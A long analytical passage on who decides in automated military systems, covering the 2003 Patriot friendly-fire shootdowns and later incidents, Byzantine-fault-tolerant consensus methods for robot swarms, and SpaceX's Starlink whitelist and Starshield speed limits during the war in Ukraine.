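A second look is only useful if the person can see something the computer missed. The Patriot's screen mainly showed the crew a symbol representing the computer's conclusion. To check that conclusion, they would have had to ask whether the object was moving like a missile, whether a friendly aircraft was due on that course, and whether any other radar could detect it. They needed information from outside the battery to answer the last two questions.

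The Defense Science Board found that this information often did not arrive. The connections that air-defence systems needed to share data and match tracks were "simply not there", although military planners tended to assume they were. A Patriot battery could be isolated, with only a weak link even to its own headquarters. If commanders take authority away from a machine in these conditions, the decision falls to people who have less information than the machine and very little time.

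Crews also had few chances to practise on real targets. The coalition had about 60 batteries and engaged nine missiles in 30 days, so on average a battery would have met a real missile about once every seven months. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens and slow to take over when something does, but partial exclusion requires crews to do both well.

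### Too much trust, or too little training and information?

Most official findings argue in some form that people trusted the machine too much. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board criticised the largely automatic operating method, which was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army expected its crews to trust the Patriot without question. He had warned about this in a 1992 working paper, and years later a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything.

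The details complicate this explanation. By the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and launched the missile themselves. Requiring human approval would have made no difference, because a person did approve the launch, relying on the computer's symbol. Before the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had already stopped trusting the system completely, which was why the launchers were on standby, but their distrust gave no one a better way to tell a real missile from a false one.

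Poor training and missing data links may also be to blame. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), listed training and interoperability problems as possible contributors to friendly fire. Better links would probably have helped in the Tornado case, since the inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

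But according to Central Command, the units were in contact with one another on 2 April, and this made matters worse. Two batteries with the same software can easily make the same mistake, and interference could have affected both radars. The link would have been useful if it had carried a different kind of evidence, such as the Navy's flight plans or a track from another type of radar.

Training explains more of what happened in both cases, if it includes what crews learned as well as how long they trained. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. Practice with the standby arrangement might have prevented the tactical director's mistaken order on 2 April, but commanders had introduced the arrangement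 in the middle of a war. The excessive trust also came partly from the training, so the two explanations overlap.

*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers broke standard launch procedures on 2 April. This does not fit easily with Hawley's claim that the crews did what they had been trained to do. Central Command's public summary gave no details of the violation, so it is hard to judge how much the violation mattered. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

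Hawley is not sure that even much better training would be enough. After decades of working with the system, he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

### From partial to almost complete exclusion

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each attack. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, had argued in the Los Angeles Times that the Patriots needed much more restrictive rules if they could not tell a missile from an aeroplane. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took the Patriots out of the fight.

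The Patriots launched no more missiles in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles arrived. The decision therefore did no harm, but that was partly luck. If Iraq had fired another missile at a crowded base, the order might have looked like a terrible mistake. By early April the coalition had overrun much of Iraq, which may have made further launches less likely, but commanders could not have been sure of that.

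The Air Force still held this authority in 2017, according to Hawley. By then the Army had added more oversight to the approval of attacks. Its training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. But the Army had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

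The British inquiry led the head of RAF Strike Command to recommend that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to show a cockpit warning whenever its IFF failed. These changes help the aircraft avoid being mistaken for a missile, whatever the battery's crew does. The Defense Science Board wanted improvements for both aircraft and batteries, including a repair of the encrypted IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over the Patriot. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF system, since training exercises had shown its poor performance many times before the war.

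### Friendly fire since 2024

Air defences have continued to hit friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected safely. The Navy published its findings a year later. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Investigators had reached similar conclusions after the Patriot incidents.

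On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. As in 2003, the defenders could not stop firing while they worked out how to avoid mistakes.

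Later reporting suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down the three F-15Es, although some early commentators saw a repeat of the Patriot incidents. Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* reported that many experts suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while the Wall Street Journal's sources pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. elbalad.news' *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران* relays a CBS News report that cites two people familiar with the incident and attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cited Congressional Research Service data that also listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

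If a fighter was responsible, its pilot misidentified three friendly jets without an automated battery making the decision. A commander who takes a decision away from a machine therefore still has to ask what the person taking over will be able to see and how long they will have to look.

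## Detecting and excluding compromised robots: experiments with robot swarms

A commander with twenty drones can check their reports against each other, which isn't possible with a single silent drone. The robots can also do some of that checking themselves. Researchers in swarm robotics, who study large groups of simple robots that coordinate without a central controller, have developed several ways of doing this. They tested the ones described here in simulations or with small laboratory robots, mostly on floors of black and white tiles, so applying the results to combat requires care.

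### How one robot misleads a group

Robots that share a task often have to agree on a number, such as a wind speed or a heading. In the simplest method, the linear consensus protocol, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own value and those of its neighbours, the robots it can receive messages from.

Suppose four robots can all hear each other. Three start with a reading of 10 and repeatedly average all four values, while the fourth reports 50 every time. After one round the first three hold 20, after two rounds 27.5, and after ten almost 48. They have followed their program correctly but are close to agreeing on the wrong number. In a larger group, the error also reaches robots that never hear the fourth one, because their neighbours pass it on in their own averages.

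Researchers call the fourth robot "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, define a Byzantine robot as one whose actual behaviour differs from its intended behaviour, whether because of a programming error, a failed part or an attack. The term therefore covers broken robots as well as compromised ones. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, add that a Byzantine robot may send different values to different neighbours. They use the narrower term "malicious" for a robot that sends all its neighbours the same value.

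### The W-MSR filter

LeBlanc and colleagues studied W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), a defence that has since become a standard method. The user first chooses a whole number F, the number of Byzantine neighbours that each robot should withstand. In every round, each robot does the following.

1. It collects its neighbours' current values.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
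3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages what is left, including its own value, and adopts the result.

The table shows one round for a robot that reads 10 itself.

| Neighbours' values | Plain mean | Filtered, F = 1 | Filtered, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11, 50 | 18 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 9, 10, 50, 50 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 10 |

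In the first row, with F = 1, the robot discards the 50 and the 9 and averages 10, 10 and 11. In the second row, two neighbours send 50. The filter removes only one 50, and the other raises the average to 23.3.

Setting F to 2 removes both false values, but in the first row it also discards the 11, a true reading. With F = 4, this robot would keep only values identical to its own. If its own sensor were faulty, it could not detect the fault from its neighbours' values.

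*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) points out that W-MSR isn't designed to identify the Byzantine robots. The filter ignores some data for one round and then starts afresh. It treated the sound neighbour that reported 9 the same way as the one that reported 50.

### Where the proof applies

LeBlanc and colleagues count the method as successful if the uncompromised robots' values converge on a single number and never leave the range in which they started. If these robots' sensors initially read between 9 and 11, they must settle on a number in that range.

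The second part is fairly easy to prove. If no more than F of a robot's neighbours are Byzantine, any value higher than every sound robot's value must come from one of those F, so the robot discards it. The same holds for any value lower than every sound robot's value. False values can therefore survive the filter only if they lie within the sound robots' range.

The robots also need enough links between them to converge. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) defines the required property, called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside that group. W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no sound robot has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Of the 2F + 1 outside neighbours, F may be Byzantine and the filter may discard another F,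 which still leaves one sound value to pull the groups together.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that, for any F above zero, some networks with slightly fewer links, which are only 2F-robust, fail to agree. A weaker condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, is necessary and sufficient for agreement when the whole network contains at most F malicious robots and each sends everyone the same value. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used a computer to check a proof of the method and its conditions.

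The (2F + 1) condition is hard for a military unit to meet. Every robot needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours, and even if all the robots can receive each other's messages, the group needs at least five members for F = 1 and nine for F = 2. *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* (2020) applies W-MSR to drones in formation, whose links change as they move. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) explains that if the links are uncertain, planners can calculate only the probability that the network meets the condition.

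### Making false reports expensive

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, compared plain averaging, W-MSR with F = 2 and a new method based on digital tokens. They simulated 20 robots that had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles was white. The true share was 75%, but up to seven Byzantine robots always reported 0%. With plain averaging, a single Byzantine robot typically worsened the other robots' estimates by more than 10 percentage points. W-MSR tolerated a few Byzantine robots, but its error rose quickly once there were more than three. Both methods failed when one robot kept inventing new identities, because each false identity counts as another neighbour.

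The comparison was somewhat unfair to W-MSR. On average, a robot had only 2.4 others in range at any moment, while the (2F + 1) condition requires at least five neighbours for F = 2. The main error measure also used the estimate of one randomly chosen robot, so if that robot was Byzantine, the error was 75 points however well the filter had protected the others.

The token method did better in most of the tests, but its errors were still large. In tests where the robots had to decide for themselves when they had reached agreement, its average error with seven Byzantine robots was about 20 points. Averaging all 20 reports would have given an error of about 26 points.

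The 2023 experiment used an improved version on real robots. Each robot keeps a copy of a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can secretly alter, and a program on the blockchain handles the reports. To send a report, a robot stakes 40 tokens. If the report is close enough to the group's current estimate, the robot gets its stake back and a share of the stakes lost by robots whose reports were rejected. In an example from the paper, the program rejects 3 of 16 reports. Those three robots lose a total of 120 tokens, and each of the other 13 gains about 9.2. A robot that keeps sending bad reports runs out of tokens and can no longer take part.

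Strobel and colleagues used up to 24 small wheeled robots, which could communicate over only 10 centimetres. In the experiment, 25% of the tiles were white, but up to nine of the robots (37.5%) always reported that none were. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas averaging all 24 reports would have given an error of about 9.4. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points.

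The security measures slowed the group. Agreement took longer with more Byzantine robots, and each new block of reports had to come at least 15 seconds after the previous one. The researchers describe their ten-hour simulations as 40 times longer than the earlier runs, which implies that the earlier runs took about 15 minutes. The blockchain software used about a quarter of each robot's processor capacity and up to 16% of its memory. It used little radio capacity, about 2 kilobytes per second per robot in the largest group.

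### How much disagreement to tolerate

The 2023 paper gives the tolerance for reports as 20 percentage points. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, gives it as 10, which fits the results better. The group's first estimate is a plain average, so if nine of 24 robots are Byzantine and report 0% when the true value is 25%, the estimate would fall to about 15.6%. The false reports are within 20 points of that and would earn a reward. With a tolerance of 10, the program rejects them and narrowly accepts the true value, which is 9.4 points from the estimate.

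By the same arithmetic, the program would start rejecting sound robots once more than 40% of the group was Byzantine. Zakir and colleagues found that the filter failed when half of an eight-robot group was Byzantine at the start. The estimate did not recover even after they added more robots, all of them sound.

They also programmed some Byzantine robots to report about 9 points below the current estimate, just inside the tolerance. This resembles the slow drift that can get past the alarm on a single drone. A minority of such robots does limited damage. If they send a third of the reports, the estimate settles about 4.5 points too low. But these robots keep their tokens, so they are still in the group when others join them.

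Compromised robots may even do better than sound ones. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared model, and the Byzantine robots submitted models that followed the current trend of the training. They consistently earned more tokens than the sound robots, especially when there were three or more Byzantine robots. Sound robots could then run short of tokens and lose their influence on the model.

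### Voting robots out

In the newer scheme, Zakir and colleagues let robots join during the mission and vote each other out. About every eight minutes, each robot examines recent reports and lists suspects. It looks first for three or more nearly identical reports, which may indicate collusion, and then for unusual values. The group removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and on at least five. The robots don't share their detection rules, which makes the rules harder to evade. Byzantine robots can vote too, and the researchers programmed them to accuse robots whose reports were close to the average.

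The most useful safeguard was probation, which required a newcomer to submit either one or ten valid reports before it could vote. In the hardest test, the researchers started with 12 sound robots and added only Byzantine ones, including two for every robot that the group removed. The Byzantine share of the group reached up to 80% with the longer probation and up to 100% with the shorter one. During the last 15 minutes, when the researchers added no more robots, the share fell below a third with the longer probation but stayed high with the shorter one, because newcomers had already voted out many of the original robots.

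These results come from ten simulated runs per setting. The researchers also made four runs with real robots, one for each combination of probation and Byzantine behaviour, and the results followed a broadly similar pattern. The similarity is encouraging, but four runs on one square metre of floor are weak evidence for a system that might one day have to exclude armed drones.

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) proposes a system of signed accusations that spread from robot to robot. Each robot uses them to work out which robots to ignore, and all the sound robots eventually end up with the same set of accusations. The method assumes that a sound robot never accuses another sound robot. This would be hard to guarantee in combat, because damage, smoke or jamming can make a sound robot look compromised.

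### When the odd report is the true one

All these methods treat disagreement as a warning sign, which makes sense when every robot is measuring the same thing. But if nine drones see an empty road and a tenth, looking elsewhere, sees tanks behind a wood, the tenth report may be the most valuable one. W-MSR would discard it, and in the token scheme the drone would lose its stake for sending it.

The experiments show a milder version of this problem. When Strobel and colleagues put all the black tiles on one side of the floor, sound robots sent accurate but very different reports. W-MSR's estimate was then off by about 10 points even without a Byzantine robot, and plain averaging did better than either secure method. In the 2026 trials, the group also voted out sound robots, partly because the test for collusion flags similar reports, which sound robots send as they approach the right answer.

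The filters also don't account for how much harm a mistake would do, whereas the threshold for excluding a single robot does. A commander could reasonably let them handle wind speed or a shared clock, but a person or a second robot should check a rare sighting before the group discards it. The person needs another source of information, though, or they will be in the same position as the Patriot crews who had only the computer's symbol to go on.

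### Provoked exclusions and divided groups

If an enemy spoofs the satellite navigation around one drone, its position reports will disagree with the other drones' reports, and the group may exclude it. Suppose four robots in a group of 12 are compromised. If the enemy can get five of the eight sound robots excluded, the compromised robots will outnumber the three sound ones left. The 2026 scheme makes this worse by sharing a removed robot's tokens among those that voted against it, even if the accusation was false.

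Broken links can have a similar effect. Three compromised robots are a quarter of a group of 12, but if jamming cuts off five robots, including those three, the compromised robots are a majority of the smaller group. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such splits, and their method offers no protection once most of the robots are Byzantine.

The blockchain can also stop accepting new blocks. In the 2023 design, a robot in a group of 24 may add only one block in every 13, so that no minority can write the record alone. If the group splits into two halves of 12, each half can add at most 12 blocks before none of its robots is allowed to add the next. Losing half the group to enemy fire would have the same effect, unless the robots had already voted the lost ones off the list. Small attack drones are often lost in such numbers, so this design would suit them badly.

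Every robot also carries the whole record of the group's reports, so investigators would need to recover only one robot to study them. This would be very useful after a battle in which most were lost. An enemy who captured one could learn just as much if the reports were not encrypted.

### Who should set F

F is a judgement about how many robots the enemy can compromise, so the commander should set it before the mission, with advice from intelligence and electronic-warfare staff. Engineers can tell the commander the highest F that the expected network supports. If the enemy could probably compromise more robots than that, the commander can add robots or links, or treat the group's estimate as unverified.

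Suppose a robot has ten neighbours and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that more than one is compromised is about 8.6%, and the chance that more than two are is about 1%. Raising F from 1 to 2 therefore makes the swarm considerably safer, but every robot then needs at least five neighbours instead of three, even if no robot turns out to be Byzantine.

If all the robots run the same software, one flaw might let the enemy take over the whole swarm, and no realistic F would help. Mixing robots with different software and sensors is a better defence, though it makes repairs and training harder.

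Zakir and colleagues suggest that people should set the removal thresholds, the voting rules and the conditions for an emergency pause, while robots vote within those limits. People could still pause the process or demand a review. Rule changes would take effect only after a delay, giving people time to reject malicious ones. The researchers have not tested this arrangement, but it suits a military chain of command better than letting the robots choose F.

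### Who may readmit a robot

W-MSR readmits robots automatically because every round starts afresh. The token scheme readmits them much more slowly. The program gives every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but a report requires 40. A robot that runs out just after block 256, about an hour into the mission, has to wait until block 1,024 before it can report again. At 15 seconds a block, that is more than three hours, even if its only problem was mud on a sensor and the mud has since fallen off. In one simulated run, two sound robots earned far fewer tokens than the others only because their first reports were inaccurate.

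A swarm can reasonably suspend a robot automatically, because waiting for a person may let a false report spread. The commander or a named officer should decide whether the robot returns, using evidence from outside the swarm, since compromised robots could vote each other back in. If a drone's navigation is suspect, flying it over a landmark at a known position might be enough of a check. If the enemy may have altered a robot's software, technicians need to reinstall the software and issue new keys, which will often mean recovering the robot first.

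Probation can help after that, but ten good reports don't prove much if the enemy knows that ten are required. The officer could start by accepting the robot's reports again, then restore its vote, and only later allow it to use its weapons.

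## Cutting a shared link: Starlink in the war in Ukraine

In the swarm experiments, the robots or their commander decide which members stay in the group, but an outside company can cut off many of Ukraine's drones. Ukrainian forces control these drones through Starlink, a satellite internet network owned by the American company SpaceX, which can disconnect any terminal. Russian forces have also used Starlink. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX tried to cut off only the Russians. Eight months later, Ukraine's own drones began losing their connection whenever they flew fast, and by early December nobody had admitted giving the order.

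### How a drone uses Starlink

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna that exchanges signals with satellites a few hundred kilometres up, which relay the data to and from stations on the ground. A drone or uncrewed boat carrying a terminal can send live video to a pilot hundreds of kilometres away. Hills and the horizon between them don't block the signal, and it is hard to jam from the ground because the antenna points at the sky.

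SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, hours after Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, publicly asked for it. Ukrainian units first used it to talk to each other and share video, and later put terminals on boats and drones.

The Starlink network needs a terminal's identity and approximate location to carry its data. SpaceX can therefore refuse service based on location, identity or speed, while the soldiers who use the terminal can only switch it off.

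### Crimea, 2022: a link that was never switched on

In September 2022 Ukrainian forces sent boats full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats lost their Starlink connection near the coast and drifted ashore without exploding. A year later, Walter Isaacson claimed in his biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast.

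Musk replied that SpaceX had switched nothing off, because it had never activated Starlink around Crimea. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it all the way to Sevastopol because the obvious aim was to sink most of the Russian fleet, and SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his own account, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to extend it. The Washington Post also corrected the extract it had printed from Isaacson's book.

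Musk later gave another reason, that American sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from activating the service there without government approval. If so, he could not lawfully have agreed without it, and his own view of the danger hardly mattered. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, objected that the ships Musk had spared went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

The correction matters for judging Musk, because refusing to help an attack is different from sabotaging one under way, but the outcome for the boats was the same either way. Their commanders had relied on coverage they apparently had not tested. Sending one unarmed boat ahead would have shown where the signal ended, although it might also have warned the Russians.

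The correction does not settle a separate allegation. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a real shutdown in late September 2022, and that it disconnected at least 100 terminals in and around the Kherson region while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs the core of the network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front. He said units carried out missions without streaming video and used attack drones for reconnaissance.

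Pilots who controlled their drones directly by radio could still fly, but headquarters that normally watched the video over Starlink could not see what was happening. The outage was short and came late in the evening, so it is weak evidence of what a day-long outage would do.

The outage hit every unit at once, so a unit could not borrow a neighbour's terminal, as it could if terminals failed one at a time. This made the outage more serious than its length suggests, since two and a half hours of downtime in a year, about 0.03%, would be excellent for an ordinary internet connection. The timing also gave commanders a clue to the cause, because when terminals fail everywhere in the same minute, the fault is almost certainly in the network, whereas a single terminal that fails may be broken or jammed.

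### How Ukraine and SpaceX separated friends from enemies

Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian forces had been using Starlink at fixed positions since at least the end of 2023, despite American sanctions. In December 2025 they began using it to guide drones on a large scale. Fedorov, by then the defence minister, said in UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* that these drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and had a pilot steering them in real time.

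On 26 January 2026, one of them circled over Kyiv for several hours and nobody stopped it. Fedorov then asked Musk in a video call to restrict the service. According to Завтра.UA's *Федоров розкрив, як переконав Маска змінити правила Starlink* (2026), Fedorov later recalled that the Ukrainians had put their chances of success at 1%, but Musk agreed during that first call.

Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected every other terminal in Ukraine. Ukraine decided who went on the list. From 3 February, civilians registered at government service centres by giving the terminal's identifiers and showing a passport. According to UNN's *Starlink Whitelist*, each person could register one terminal without showing the device, or up to three by bringing them along. Soldiers used a separate secure channel. Many had bought their own terminals, which they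 could register without handing them over to the army or disclosing their account details.

SpaceX also applied a speed limit. Terminals in Ukraine restarted if they moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover six kilometres before its terminal restarted. A speed limit needs no list, but it applies equally to Russian drones, Ukrainian drones and cars on a motorway.

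### What the Russians lost, and what the Ukrainians lost with them

Russian forces' Starlink terminals began to fail in large numbers on 4 and 5 February. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Fedorov, called it a catastrophe for the enemy. He claimed that Russian command and control had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). One pro-Kremlin blogger admitted there was no alternative for the moment, while another pointed out that the Russians still had their radios.

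Ukrainian officers at the front were more cautious. In Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, a marine officer said the assaults had slowed but not stopped, and the chief of staff of the Azov Corps saw no noticeable change. A drone operator expected the cut to gain Ukraine only a few weeks. They had less reason than the defence ministry to present the cut as a triumph, but they spoke within a day or so of it. In August, Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026) stated that the restriction had helped Ukrainian counterattacks in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions. The cut probably hurt the Russians, but it fell well short of causing a collapse.

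SpaceX cut off some Ukrainians too. Tetiana Chornovol, a combat officer, wrote that two of her positions had lost communication and her unit had to bring in another system. Beskrestnov acknowledged problems among soldiers who had not submitted their private terminals for registration. Kent and colleagues also mention a drone pilot who had registered immediately and noticed no disruption. The ministry warned that registration could take up to 48 hours to take effect, according to UNN's *How Starlink verification works in Ukraine*, so a unit that replaced a destroyed terminal might have spent two days without a working one.

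### How accurate the list has to be

Let B be what a force gains from a shared service and E what the enemy gains from it. Let u be the share of B that the force loses because some of its own terminals are missing from the list. Let s be the share of E that the enemy keeps because some of its terminals are on it. Leaving the service open is worth B − E, and cutting everybody off is worth nothing. A selective cut is worth (1 − u)B − sE, so it beats leaving the service open when

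(1 − s)E > uB.

Suppose Ukraine gained five times as much from Starlink as Russia did, and the list left Russia with a tenth of its use. The list was worth imposing as long as Ukrainian forces lost less than 18% of their own use. A complete cut would have been far worse for Ukraine than doing nothing.

The first error, u, is largest on the first day and falls as units register. The second, s, starts low and rises as the enemy learns how to get onto the list. SpaceX started disconnecting terminals only a day or two after civilian registration opened. Waiting another week would have kept more Ukrainian users connected, but Russia could have flown more drones in the meantime.

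### One agent, a thousand terminals

By July 2026 the second error had become a serious problem. *Russian agent detained who verified over 1,000 Starlink terminals for Russia* reports the arrest of a man in Dnipro who had registered the terminals at post offices using other people's details. If the limits announced in February had still applied, he would have needed at least 334 names, even with three terminals under each. In another case, two agents in Kyiv registered 76 terminals with forged passports and the help of a post-office employee, according to *SSU has exposed two Russian collaborators*.

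Yurii Butusov, who commands a drone company, complained that anyone could have a terminal activated just by giving its number. His *In interests of national security, Starlink registration procedure must be changed immediately* proposed that owners appear in person with the device and a passport while officials record them on video. He also wanted somebody to watch the officials, which would have been necessary in the Kyiv case. Stricter checks lower s but raise u again, because soldiers and civilians near the front must travel and queue.

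Location could provide another check. If a terminal registered to a pensioner in Dnipro is transmitting from behind Russian lines, the registration is probably false. But Ukrainian drones also fly there, so location alone does not prove that Russian forces are using a terminal.

The list at least makes mistakes easy to undo. After both sets of arrests, the security service blocked every terminal the suspects had registered, without having to find any of them. Khimich doubts that any such system can be reliable while civilians can freely buy the equipment. He argues that a government must either restrict civilian use or accept that the enemy will exploit it.

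### The speed limit of October 2026

Ukraine's fast drones used Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, which has stronger encryption than Starlink but runs on the same satellites. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when they moved fast. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) relayed the first complaints.

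On 15 October Ukrainian media reported that service was back to normal, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). The same day, a person in the defence ministry told Reuters that the terminals worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. TechRadar dates the return of full speed to 24 October, but the problems came back in November. On 12 November President Zelensky wrote publicly that Ukrainian units had been recording disruptions for several days. By late November the speed limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to two military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*.

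The drone had no fault and the Russians had not interfered with the signal, but to a pilot, a link that fails at speed looks much like jamming or a faulty antenna. A unit could have tested for the speed limit by flying level over its own territory at 150 kilometres an hour and then at 170. The Ukrainian military investigated the November disruptions and concluded that they were systematic rather than random.

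According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), the limit roughly halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones. An attack drone then needs 56 minutes instead of 28 to reach a target 150 kilometres away, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot at it. The effect is worse for interceptors, which are drones that ram incoming drones. With five minutes' warning, an interceptor can travel 27 kilometres at 320 kilometres an hour but only 13 kilometres at 160, so the slower drone can defend about a quarter of the area that the faster one can.

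The extent of the damage is less certain. An unnamed Ukrainian official claimed that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new limit (Katola, 2026, *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*). The Kyiv Independent's sources said only that, under the late-November limit, losses were extremely high on some missions and the military cancelled others. Zelensky said Russian strikes had got through because the interceptors were too slow. TechRadar cites an interception rate of about 80% in early October, before the limit, but gives no rate for the weeks after it took effect.

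### Who gave the order?

Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides any limits. Two American officials and a Western one partly supported his account in Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). They said the Pentagon had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but they didn't say who in the White House had made the decision.

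The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the limit himself. *Musk's Starlink slowdown hampered Ukraine's drone operations, WSJ reports* (Geo News, 2026) notes that Reuters could not verify this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had issued any instructions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said SpaceX was a private company that the president could not command, and President Trump said he didn't think either he or Musk was responsible. SpaceX denied that anything had changed.

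The two main reports can both be right if the White House requested the limit and Musk ordered it. That would fit the accounts of everyone's sources, though not the denials. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk holds a switch over the war in Ukraine*, one person told the Journal that Musk had spoken to Trump and other officials before imposing the limit.

The reasons are also unclear. Musk accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". That would justify limits on ordinary Starlink but not on Starshield, which is for military users. CBS News reported that Musk disliked the impression that his company was profiting from the war, according to *Za upočasnitvijo Starshielda naj bi stal Elon Musk*, a Slovenian news report.

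Some Ukrainian officials suspected political pressure. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices and had been demanding that Ukraine stop them. But Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* points out that Ukraine did not use Starlink for those long-range attacks. Even if the limit was meant to punish the refinery attacks, it did not hinder them and instead weakened Ukraine's defence of its cities.

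Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. Zelensky also objected to extending that restriction to occupied land, saying that this partly recognised the land as not Ukrainian.

In a letter to Musk on 13 November, senior members of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote that SpaceX had not explained who had authorised the restrictions or whether it could impose them alone. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was running a separate inquiry, gave the company until 4 January 2027 to hand over documents.

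This left a Ukrainian commander with few decisions to make. In February he could make sure that his terminals were on the list and complain to his ministry if they weren't. In October he could slow his drones, go back to older radios or cancel the mission. His ministry could not restore the link either, and Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that Ukraine could only guess who would make the decision.

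A company can reasonably want some control over its own network. That control lets it block an enemy that smuggles in terminals, as SpaceX did in February, and the company may not want to take part in every attack its customers plan. Commanders can plan around limits they know in advance, but the October limit took effect without warning while the drones were in use, so crews discovered it when flights failed.

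### Preparing for the next loss

After the July 2025 outage, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a Ukrainian system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters that depending on the internet to command units was a huge risk. He recommended local communications that work without it. A company headquarters could then see its own drones' video even if the general staff in Kyiv could not.

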